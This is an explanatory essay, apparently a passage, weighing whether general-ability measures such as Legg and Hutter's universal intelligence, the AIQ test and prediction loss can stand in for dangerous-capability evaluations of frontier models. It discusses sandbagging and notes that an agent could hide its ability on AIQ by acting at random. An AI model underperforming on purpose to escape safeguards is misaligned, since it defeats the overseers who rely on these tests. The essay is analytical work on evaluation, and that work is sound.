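# Can measures of general capability serve as dangerous-capability evaluations?

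## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure, and what averaging over environments means

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, a specific kind of serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a protected computer network. Companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier models, run these tests before release, and outside bodies run some of their own. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that rely on these tests, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. In these frameworks, the developer names in advance the capabilities it would find intolerable without safeguards, then checks new models for them.

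Another way to measure an AI system is to test it on many games, tasks or texts, most of them harmless, and combine the results into a single score for general ability, without considering harm. Such a score might do part of the job of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Developers might use it to flag models that need closer testing, or even to decide when a model needs safeguards, restrictions or a halt. Judging whether the score can serve these purposes requires knowing how existing evaluations work and what problems they have.

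### How an evaluation reaches a verdict

A dangerous-capability evaluation begins with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause the harm, what steps they would take, and what currently stops them. The obstacles matter most. If novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skill, that skill is a bottleneck, and a model that supplies it removes the bottleneck. Evaluators cannot ask anyone to build the weapon, so they devise tasks that stand in for the steps. They then compare the model's results with those of people working without it, often experts who took the same test. In a more ambitious design, one group of novices attempts the steps with the model and another with ordinary online resources. The difference between the groups' results is the model's "uplift". A result that reaches a set threshold triggers a specified duty to act.

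A model that fails at a necessary step cannot guide a novice through the whole scenario, so failure is evidence against danger, provided that the step really is necessary and the testers got the model's best performance. Success is weaker evidence of danger because, as the Forum points out, a controlled trial removes some of the obstacles a real attacker would face, such as getting materials and a laboratory.

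Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a full biological example in its September 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The scenario concerns people with basic technical training, say an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain a known biological or chemical weapon and use it. Three automated tests stand for parts of the biological route:

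- Two long virology tasks ask for a complete plan for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87.
- A set of virology questions with images has a human yardstick, the experts' average of 0.221. The model scored 0.58.
- A design task asks for DNA fragments that would slip past the checks of companies that synthesise DNA to order. Even the lower level of concern requires success on all ten pathogens in the test. The model succeeded on one.

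Several of these scores come from an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards, because safety training makes a model refuse such requests, and a refusal looks like inability. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the line and decided to treat it as though it had. As a result, Anthropic uses filters that monitor conversations as they happen, controls who may get an exemption from them, and secures the model against theft.

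Cyber evaluations have the same structure. The scenario might be an attacker who finds an unknown flaw in a piece of software and exploits it. Evaluators usually substitute "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and they calibrate the specialised ones against human experts. More realistic versions put the model in a sealed test environment and ask it to carry out a whole chain of attack without human guidance. Here too, a threshold can delay a release without anyone having to show that the model has crossed it. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

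### Why evaluators want a complement

The most informative of these tests require a lot of resources. The Forum calls threat simulations extremely resource intensive and doubts that developers can run them for every model. Anthropic skips uplift trials for some models that do not advance the frontier. For Mythos 5.1, it did run an exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Independent graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, which suggests that the model closed much of the gap in expertise. But with only five teams, a modest difference between specialists and generalists could easily go undetected.

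Cheaper, automated tests have a different weakness. They become saturated, which means the best models score so near the top that the results no longer distinguish between them. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research were already saturated by the time of its February 2026 risk report. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that reviewed the report, observed that the verdict therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. In August, Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Axios quoted, that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In September it did not run them for Mythos 5.1, because recent models had exceeded the highest human scores on many of them.

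The same shift is happening in biology. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 verdict, MCNAIR traces the newest automated test for novel weapons to a system card of 28 May 2026. The test involves designing RNA sequences, and 57 skilled people have taken it since 2018. By September, one of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts at the prediction half had outscored the best of them.

A nearly saturated test still gives an estimate of capability, but a very imprecise one. METR summarises a model's results on its software tests as a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A threshold of 10 or 40 hours would fall inside that interval, so the test could not show whether the model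 was above or below it.

METR has since added harder tasks. The full title of its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks are open-ended, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result is informative, and the task will not saturate soon, but human experts had to score it, so avoiding saturation this way brings back the problem of cost.

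Some results are too close to the cutoff to be conclusive, such as a score of 0.81 against a cutoff of 0.80. The threshold for novel weapons, which concerns help to well-resourced teams, is even harder to judge. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Human raters do not remove the difficulty, because they can disagree. When chemists rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it a score of zero.

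Critics complain that in this grey zone test scores no longer determine the verdict. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that an older OpenAI model, o3, matched or beat the human experts on most of its biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it below the threshold without saying what result would have changed that verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asks what higher score would have triggered the threshold for Anthropic's newest model. Mowshowitz agrees with the biological verdict, so the complaint is more about method than outcome. Anthropic does give reasons for such verdicts, which for Mythos 5.1 included weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment. These are reasonable grounds, but they are expert impressions, and another expert might weigh them differently. METR (2026) reached a similar position on automated research. It would probably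 have rejected the conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low if it had only the evidence in the February risk report, but it accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

Dangerous skills seem to arrive along with harmless ones. Anthropic says it did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and that any skill the model has at them probably reflects general gains. The Mythos 5.1 card says that narrow biological tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make all biological research more productive. If dangerous skills do arrive this way, a measure of general ability should carry some information about specific dangers, though how much is an empirical question.

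Developers already make limited use of this connection. They compare a new model with one already judged safe, and if the new model consistently scores lower, it may need no further testing. The Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. The comparison can use broad benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring) as well as biology or cyber questions. It works best for models far below the thresholds, because near them, the Forum warns, a small gain on a benchmark could correspond to a meaningful step towards danger.

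### Agents, environments and weights

General measures of capability involve an agent and an environment. An *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, such as a language model, a chess program, or a person. An *environment* is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and a score. A game is an environment. So is a software task, where the actions are edits and commands, the observations are error messages, and the score is the share of checks that the finished program passes. Text prediction also counts if the action is to assign probabilities to the possible next words and the score depends on the probability assigned to the actual next word.

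An *environment-averaged measure* turns many such scores into one. With n environments, scores s₁ to sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, it is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. An ordinary average is the case in which all the weights are equal. The formula looks innocuous, but a great deal depends on the weights. Take two imaginary systems and three tasks, each scored from 0 to 1:

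| | Logic puzzles | Software repair | Finding exploitable flaws | Average, equal weights | Average, weights ½, ¼, ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| System B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, B scores higher overall. If the puzzles get twice the weight of the other tasks, A scores higher, although neither system has changed. A scores 0.4 higher than B on puzzles and 0.5 lower on flaws, so A leads whenever the weight on puzzles is more than 1.25 times the weight on flaws. The scores don't determine which side of that ratio is correct. For someone worried about cyberattacks, the second weighting ranks the less worrying system first.

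The ranking of two systems does not depend on the weights only if one system does at least as well as the other on every task that could receive weight. Otherwise somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice can be implicit in how the tasks are scored or selected. Scoring the third task out of 10 instead of out of 1, and then adding up the raw scores, multiplies its influence by ten. Adding five more puzzles to the set similarly increases the influence of puzzles.

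This happened when METR (2026) enlarged the pool of tasks behind its time horizons in January 2026. The horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024 when measured on the old pool, and every 89 days when measured on the new one. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and concluded that evaluators need to define the distribution of tasks they mean to measure over.

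### Three families of general measure

One family of measures tries to weight environments by principle. The purest example is universal intelligence, proposed by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It averages performance over every environment that a computer program could produce, giving simpler environments more weight. Nobody can calculate it exactly, so practical versions sample environments or approximate the average. Prediction loss also belongs to this family. It measures how poorly, on average, a model predicts each next piece of unseen text, and developers can track it during training.

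A second family of measures statistically combines scores from existing benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a statistician can look for a single dimension behind the scores and place every model along it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a current example, and Anthropic already uses its own variant to help judge whether AI progress is speeding up. What the dimension can reflect still depends on which benchmarks people happened to build.

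The third family uses procedural generation, in which a program creates mazes, puzzles or coding problems from random seeds. Evaluators can generate new tasks for each test, so a developer cannot train a model on the exact items beforehand. Whoever writes the generator sets the weighting by deciding what kinds of task it can make and how often each kind appears.

### Four requirements, and two directions of cheating

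A general measure must meet four requirements to be useful alongside dangerous-capability evaluations. Evaluators must be able to compute it for a real model on a finite budget. They must be able to use it to compare systems from different developers. Its results must be hard to fake. It must also be linked to harm, so that a higher value is evidence about the harm people could do with the model or the model could do by itself.

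Existing evaluations do best on the last of these, because threat scenarios shape them from the start. They do less well on comparison, because companies choose their own tasks and marks, and the Forum notes that developers can run and score even the same benchmark inconsistently. Readers also see only what the company lets outside evaluators publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

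The third requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because scores can be falsified upward or downward. A company selling a model wants a high score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) tells customers that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A developer facing a threshold has reason to want a low score, since a high one may bring expensive safeguards or a delay. Often the same company has both incentives for the same model, though it may still report honestly in both cases.

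Inflated and deflated scores also call for different defences. Fresh tasks work well against a developer that has trained on the answers. They don't show whether a low score comes from lack of ability, half-hearted testing, refusals, or sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance of a model or of those who prepare it for the test. A developer can even change the threshold without changing the score. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but a model can now help threat actors a good deal and still fall below the threshold, however well its abilities are measured.

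## The universal intelligence measure and the tests built from it

Someone has to choose the weights in any average over environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to remove human judgment from that choice as far as possible by weighting each environment according to the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They wanted a single scale for flies, chess computers and people, so they could not rely on the subjects that human examiners consider important.

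### The formula

In words, Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula, the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

Formally, the agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. After each action, the environment, μ, returns a score called a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best policy with fair coins is to guess "one" every time, but "none" or "two" may be better if the coins are biased, and a good player notices this after some rounds and switches. The environment contains the goal, because it determines what earns a reward, and the agent has to work out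 what the goal is.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. In an endless game, the total could be infinite. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, but the discount rate then determines how far ahead a good agent needs to look. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter avoid picking a rate by limiting E to environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. E contains every such environment that a computer can simulate, including games of chance.

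K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will print it. An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves it. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

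Equal weights are impossible because E has infinitely many members, but Legg and Hutter also have a positive reason for favouring simple environments. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers just as well, and its next value is 58. People say 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a habit known as Occam's razor, and intelligence tests count that answer as correct. Giving simple environments more weight favours agents with the same preference. *The program is still there* (2026) gives a reason to think this preference is a good one. A short program has no room to store the rest of a series, so if it keeps predicting correctly, it must have captured something of the process behind the series.

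A simple environment is not necessarily easy. A complex environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does, while a short program can pose a very hard problem, such as factoring an enormous number. So a few hazardous problems, some of them in codebreaking, may have short descriptions and receive substantial weight in the measure. But most of the tasks that worry safety evaluators need long descriptions, because they involve particular organisms, laboratories or computer networks.

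AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described before the measure existed, gets the highest possible score. It starts with the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as its degrees of belief about which environment it is in. After each observation, it shifts belief towards the environments that best fit what it has seen. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. An agent's universal intelligence score is its expected reward under those same starting weights, so AIXI maximises the score by construction, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. They derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed around AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

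Further down the scale, the measure puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher than one that acts at random. Remembering two steps back raises the score, and also planning two steps ahead raises it further. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores below the agent with the table because it plays chess superbly but fails at everything else, and chess is only one environment with a small weight. This is the right result for a measure of general intelligence, but it should alarm a safety evaluator, because a narrow system that designed pathogens as well as Deep Blue played chess would get the same very low score.

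Nobody can compute the score exactly for any interesting agent. The sum has infinitely many terms, and its weights cannot be computed because they depend on the lengths of shortest programs. *The program is still there* states that no general procedure can certify that a program is the shortest. That would require ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will stop. Finding a short program shows only that the complexity is at most that program's length.

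Legg and Hutter do not see this as a defect in a definition, and they compare intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians had defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, anyone could construct a thoroughly regular sequence that passes them all. They argue that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and accept that tests only approximate it. That seems right for a definition, but a developer deciding whether to release a model can use only the approximation, and people who want to game the result will game the approximation too.

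### What happens to a harmful task

The weights fall off extremely fast:

| Length of shortest program | Weight of the environment |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.00098 |
| 50 bits | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 100 bits | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 200 bits | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶¹ |

Two hundred bits, the size of 25 characters of ordinary text, is enough to make the point, though a simulated company network with realistic flaws would need far more.

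Two systems could perform identically everywhere except in one 200-bit environment, where success means carrying out some harmful task. If one collects the full reward there and the other collects nothing, their universal intelligence differs by about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. If the failing system then raised its reward in a single 10-bit game by one billionth, it would gain about 10⁴⁸ times as much as it lost by failing the harmful task. An evaluator who drew environments at random in proportion to their weights would need more than 10⁶⁰ draws, on average, to encounter the harmful task once. No feasible test of this kind could detect the difference, and a threshold on the total score would not separate the two systems.

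However, dangerous skills are rarely confined to one task. An agent that can find flaws in unfamiliar software will presumably do well in many environments. Each long program has a tiny weight, but there are up to 2²⁰⁰ programs of 200 bits, so a broad ability might change the total noticeably even when no single task does.

But this helps less than one might hope, because the weights sum to at most 1, so the share left for environments above a given length must shrink towards zero as the length grows. Two agents can therefore have the same total to fifty decimal places and perform completely differently in the complex environments where the danger lies. And when a score rises because of a broad ability, it doesn't show whether that ability extends to the harmful case.

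### The choice of reference machine

All these figures assume a fixed reference machine. Program lengths depend on the programming language, and a different language gives different weights.

The invariance theorem limits how much Kolmogorov complexity can depend on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can run another's programs if it first loads an interpreter. If c bits are enough for an interpreter in either direction, switching machines changes no complexity by more than c bits. A shift of 100 bits hardly matters when the complexity is millions of bits. But the universal intelligence formula puts complexity in an exponent, so a shift of c bits multiplies or divides a weight by 2^c, which is about 10³⁰ for c = 100. Since short programs carry most of the weight, a shift of that size can rearrange the whole ranking.

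It is easy to build a machine that exploits this. Take any universal machine and change it so that the one-bit program "0" produces the harmful environment from the previous example. Every other program works as before, with a "1" in front. The new machine is still universal, and each old program has grown by a single bit. But the harmful task now has a weight of one half, and the weights of all the others have halved. The new score is roughly

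½ × (performance on the harmful task) + ½ × (the old score).

This is a legitimate universal intelligence measure, and it is also mostly a dangerous-capability evaluation. But somebody had to choose the dangerous task and write it into the machine. The universal formula doesn't help with that choice, which is the hard part of the evaluations that developers already run.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. Bill Hibbard pressed the objection in 2009, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, conceded that it was perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that even AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if its reference machine differs from the examiner's.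 They also proved that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine.

The main construction in these proofs is what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. For any policy, however foolish, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no reward after the first departure from it. One can choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight. An AIXI that starts with those weights as its beliefs will follow the policy, because it expects to lose all future reward if it departs. It never learns that this belief is false, since it would have to depart from the policy to find out. If the policy predicts every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, the dogmatic AIXI is right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing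 at random.

An examiner can rig the measure more directly. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads to either full reward forever or none, and they give this environment a weight of 0.999. Every agent with a fixed first action then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, and its other abilities barely affect the score.

Requiring that a machine need only a short interpreter to run ordinary programs would not exclude the dogmatic machine. Its interpreter takes just 10 bits if the agent is to abandon the policy only when its expected reward drops below 0.001. One could also require that the machine have a short description on an ordinary machine, but this would require deciding which machine is ordinary. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a natural machine by calculating how easily universal machines simulate one another, and found that the calculation has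 no stable answer.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the finding that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and notes that adding a good method of exploration helps. An agent that explores can discover that a threat is empty. But exploration only improves the agent, and the examiner still has to choose the weights for the score.

The standard defence of the measure is that natural machines behave sensibly and nobody would pick a dogmatic one by accident. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make only a minor difference for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness add that very powerful agents should do well on any machine if they can practise on sample environments before the test. This defence is a reasonable reply to the pathological cases.

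It is less convincing for judging danger, because natural machines also favour some skills over others. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that can be described compactly using lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. Any simple machine will emphasise small, abstract puzzles. They say one would want a complex machine that resembles the real world, so that the measure included each challenge about as often as agents meet it there. They did not try to build one. Even if someone did, catastrophic misuse would be rare in the test because it is rare in the real world.

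### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Whether a natural machine does behave sensibly is something one can check, and Legg and Veness checked it. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, uses a tiny programming language called BF. The language has eight one-character commands, to which they added a ninth that produces a random symbol. The test runs as follows:

1. A sampler draws commands at random until the end marker comes up. Every string of BF commands is a valid program, so the result always describes some environment. Long programs turn up less often than short ones.
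2. The sampler strips out commands that cancel each other, and rejects programs that lack either a command to read the agent's actions or a command to write a reply.
3. The agent and the program take turns. After each action the program has 1,000 computation steps in which to return a reward between −100 and +100 and an observation. The tester discards programs that take too long. About 90% finish in time.
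4. The agent plays each program a second time with the sign of every reward reversed. An agent that acts at random therefore scores zero on average.
5. The tester averages the agent's results over all the programs.

The estimate is thus the average (1/N) × (V₁ + … + V_N), where N is the number of sampled programs and each V is the reward from one trial. It needs no explicit weights, because the sampling already accounts for them. It also doesn't require finding the shortest program for each environment. An older test from 1998, the C-test, did calculate the complexity of its questions, which meant running more than two trillion programs for a program of 15 symbols. However, the estimate departs slightly from the original definition, because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, whereas Legg and Hutter counted only the shortest.

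Legg and Veness reduced the noise from random sampling in several ways. They drew more samples from the kinds of program on which an agent's results varied most, which made the test about four times as efficient. When comparing two agents, they could give both the same programs, so that neither benefited from getting easier ones.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, using 10,000 samples for each except the slowest, MC-AIXI. Random chooses actions blindly. Freq picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores what it observes. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead. In trials of 100,000 turns, Random scored lowest, at zero, followed by Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI,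 as Legg and Veness expected.

The result changed little when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols the environments could use, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, and raised the limit on computation. When they let MC-AIXI search harder before each move, its score rose, as it should. The dogmatic machines of the theory played no part. But these were all small changes to one language, and Legg and Veness call the outcome a single data point. The ranking also depended on trial length. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials because its elaborate model of the world takes a long time to learn. A threshold on the AIQ scale would therefore have to specify a trial length, which the formula does not provide.

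AIQ meets some of the requirements for a useful general measure. Evaluators can compute it, and they can compare any two agents on it once they have fixed the settings. It also offers some protection against cheating, since the sampler can produce new programs for every test. Leike and Hutter observe that reaching the lowest possible universal intelligence score is as hard as reaching the highest, because an agent that reliably avoids reward must understand its environment as well as one that reliably finds it. So an agent that deliberately did badly on AIQ might reveal its ability by scoring well below zero. But it could hide its ability by acting at random, which would give it a score of zero.

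The test has no link to harm. Almost 40% of the environments it samples come from programs of ten commands or fewer. The shortest programs do little of interest, and Legg and Veness found many programs of about 30 commands incomprehensible. An agent does well by learning arbitrary regularities from scratch, so it gains nothing from the knowledge of virology or operating systems that makes a language model dangerous in the wrong hands.

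### The anytime test, tried on people

AIQ ranked artificial agents in a plausible order, but its designers did not try it on people. In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed an "anytime test" that was meant to work for any subject, including animals, robots and extraterrestrials. It would start with simple environments and adjust their complexity to the subject's results, so that an examiner could stop at any moment and have an estimate, which would improve with more time.

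Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), supervised by Hernández-Orallo, tested a simplified prototype. Each environment is a set of cells with paths between them. Two objects, Good and Evil, move around the cells in a repeating pattern. Good leaves a positive reward where it lands and Evil a negative one, and both rewards vanish after one turn. The subject can see all the cells and does well by predicting where Good will go next and being there when it arrives. Scores run from −1 to 1, and random movement earns about 0.

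Twenty doctoral students, researchers and professors from a university department took part. Each played seven environments of three to nine cells, for a total of 350 moves. The screen used coloured squares and neutral symbols so that nothing marked Evil as bad. A Q-learning program played the same environments through an interface suited to software.

The people scored 0.237 on average and the program scored 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant overall (P = 0.506) or at any particular size of environment. Both did worse as the pattern of movements became more complex, and the decline was more consistent for the program.

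A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its makers claim. One way to check this is to give the test to subjects whose ranking is already known. Insa Cabrera assumed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, an algorithm that is little more than a table of numbers with a rule for updating it, but the prototype did not distinguish between them. Insa Cabrera concluded that the prototype measures something related to intelligence, though not assuredly intelligence itself, and that it fails as a universal test.

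The trial's design may partly explain the result. It had only twenty human participants, most of whom said they did not understand how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and some found the colours distracting. Insa Cabrera had also tuned the program's settings in advance, trying 400 combinations over 1,000 sessions each, while the people had no preparation. The prototype also left out the adaptive part of the design, so the trial is weak evidence of how the full anytime test would perform. But these problems do not fully explain the result, because the gap in general ability between a professor and a lookup table is enormous, and a valid test should not need a large sample to detect it.

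Insa Cabrera's explanation is that weighting the distribution towards short programs produces simple, repetitive patterns. It almost never produces environments where subjects can build on earlier learning or make use of other agents, which people are good at. Legg and Veness give a similar explanation, that the environments have a simple random structure well suited to algorithms. If these explanations are right, the problem comes from the formula itself, because the short programs that dominate the sum leave little room for most of what makes human intelligence useful or dangerous.

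The trial also shows how a threshold could flag a harmless system. If a regulator had required safeguards on any system that reached the human average of 0.237, the rule would have applied to Q-learning, a textbook method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989.

### Complexity tests for language models

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies Kolmogorov complexity to language models. Each model is given a sequence of numbers and asked to write the shortest program that prints it. The length of a working program is an upper bound on the sequence's complexity, so a model cannot get credit for compression it has not achieved. The supply of sequences is practically endless, and examiners can move on to longer ones if models master the short ones.

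Yoran and colleagues took sequences, most 128 bytes long, from speech recordings, human DNA and Wikipedia. They also made artificial sequences by running random programs in a small programming language they designed. The table gives the percentage of sequences for which each model wrote a program that worked.

| Model | Audio (8-bit) | DNA | Text | Artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 3.9 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
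| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 15.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 44.7 |
| SeqCoder, 8 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 |

The first three are general models from 2024, and today's models are much stronger, so the low scores aren't evidence of what current models can do. The results still show how accuracy alone can mislead an evaluator, because a program can be correct without compressing anything, for instance by containing the whole sequence and printing it. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of the correct programs by Llama 405B and GPT-4o, and found that more than 95% of those for natural data did little more than repeat the input. GPT-4o's working programs were on average between 1.3 and 1.9 times as long as the output of gzip, a common compression tool from the 1990s. Its 54.2% accuracy on text therefore mostly reflects careful copying.

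Yoran and colleagues made SeqCoder by training the small Llama model on a million artificial sequences together with the programs that had produced them. Its score on fresh artificial sequences rose from 8.5% to 92.5%, and its programs were little more than half as long as gzip's output, but it could do almost nothing on natural data. Yoran and colleagues say that the compression metric cannot be gamed, which is true in the narrow sense that a model must actually compress the sequences to score well, as SeqCoder did. But the result should interest anyone thinking about thresholds, because training on the source of the questions gave a small model a far higher score than GPT-4o without making it more capable in general.

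Some researchers have argued that training a language model to predict the next token makes it approximate Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction. Solomonoff induction considers all the programs that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. If the researchers were right, ordinary language models would already be partway to AIXI, and a developer could track their progress towards universal intelligence by measuring how well they predict text.

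Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) tested this directly in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They gave 26 versions of open language models streams of digits from a known class of 177,591 programs and recorded the probability each model gave to every possible next digit. The models had between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters.

Their yardstick comes from a simple property of mixtures. Suppose a predictor divides its credence among many rules and gives one tenth to a crude rule that looks only at how often each digit has come up so far. Whatever digits follow, the predictor must assign them at least a tenth of the probability that the crude rule assigns them. Its cumulative log loss can therefore never exceed the crude rule's by more than log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A predictor that behaved like a Solomonoff mixture with that much credence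 in the crude rule would always stay within this limit.

None of the 26 models did. After 24 digits, even the best model was 4.5 bits behind the crude rule. The median model was 36.5 bits behind, and the worst had lost 128 bits. On longer streams of 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the crude rule a much smaller share, while others kept falling further behind. The models also assigned probability to continuations that no program in the class produces. Zenil and colleagues found no evidence that larger size or further training after the initial phase brought models closer to a mixture over programs.

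This is evidence against treating good text prediction as a sign that a model is approaching AIXI. It does not show that prediction is a poor guide to ability in general, because a model can be bad at continuing strings of digits and very good at chemistry. The results also do not cover the strongest current systems. Zenil and colleagues say that frontier models such as Fable and Astra now also build and check explicit symbolic models. They consider these systems better candidates for this kind of induction, though still limited.

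## Prediction loss as a general measure, and the proposal to cap it

The digit-stream experiments by Zenil and colleagues undercut one argument for treating prediction loss as a measure of general ability, namely that good text predictors are on their way to becoming AIXI. A simpler argument still holds, which is that text records much of what people know how to do, so a model that keeps getting better at predicting it has presumably learned more of those things. Developers already calculate the loss during training and don't need human graders for it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use the loss to decide when to stop.

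### Why prediction and compression are the same task

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a text is

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T),

where T is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token the model was certain of adds nothing to the sum. A token with probability ½ adds 0.69, and one with probability 1/100 adds 4.6. The unit is the nat, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. Perplexity is e^L, so a model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, and is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" and "cross-entropy" are other names for L.

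Arithmetic coding turns any such predictor into a compressor. The sender and the receiver both have a copy of the model. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible first token, with lengths equal to the model's probabilities. The sender keeps the segment for the token that actually occurs, divides it in the same way for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. The length of the final segment is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that occurred. The sender then transmits a binary number that falls inside that segment. The receiver uses the model to make the same divisions and reads off the tokens one by one.

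Picking out a segment of length w takes about −log₂ w bits, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the compressed file is as long as the model's total loss in bits, to within a bit or two. If the model gives the right token a probability of ¼, that token takes two bits, and a better model that gives it ½ needs only one. Conversely, a compressor that stores a text in n bits has in effect given it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ.

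Compression links prediction loss to universal intelligence. Kolmogorov complexity is the limit of compression, and the mixture of programs that AIXI uses for prediction comes within a constant of that limit on any text. A lower loss is therefore closer to the same limit, provided one also counts the size of the model. But predicting a fixed text is a very restricted environment. The agent's actions don't affect what comes next, so exploration and planning, which the universal measure rewards, bring no benefit.

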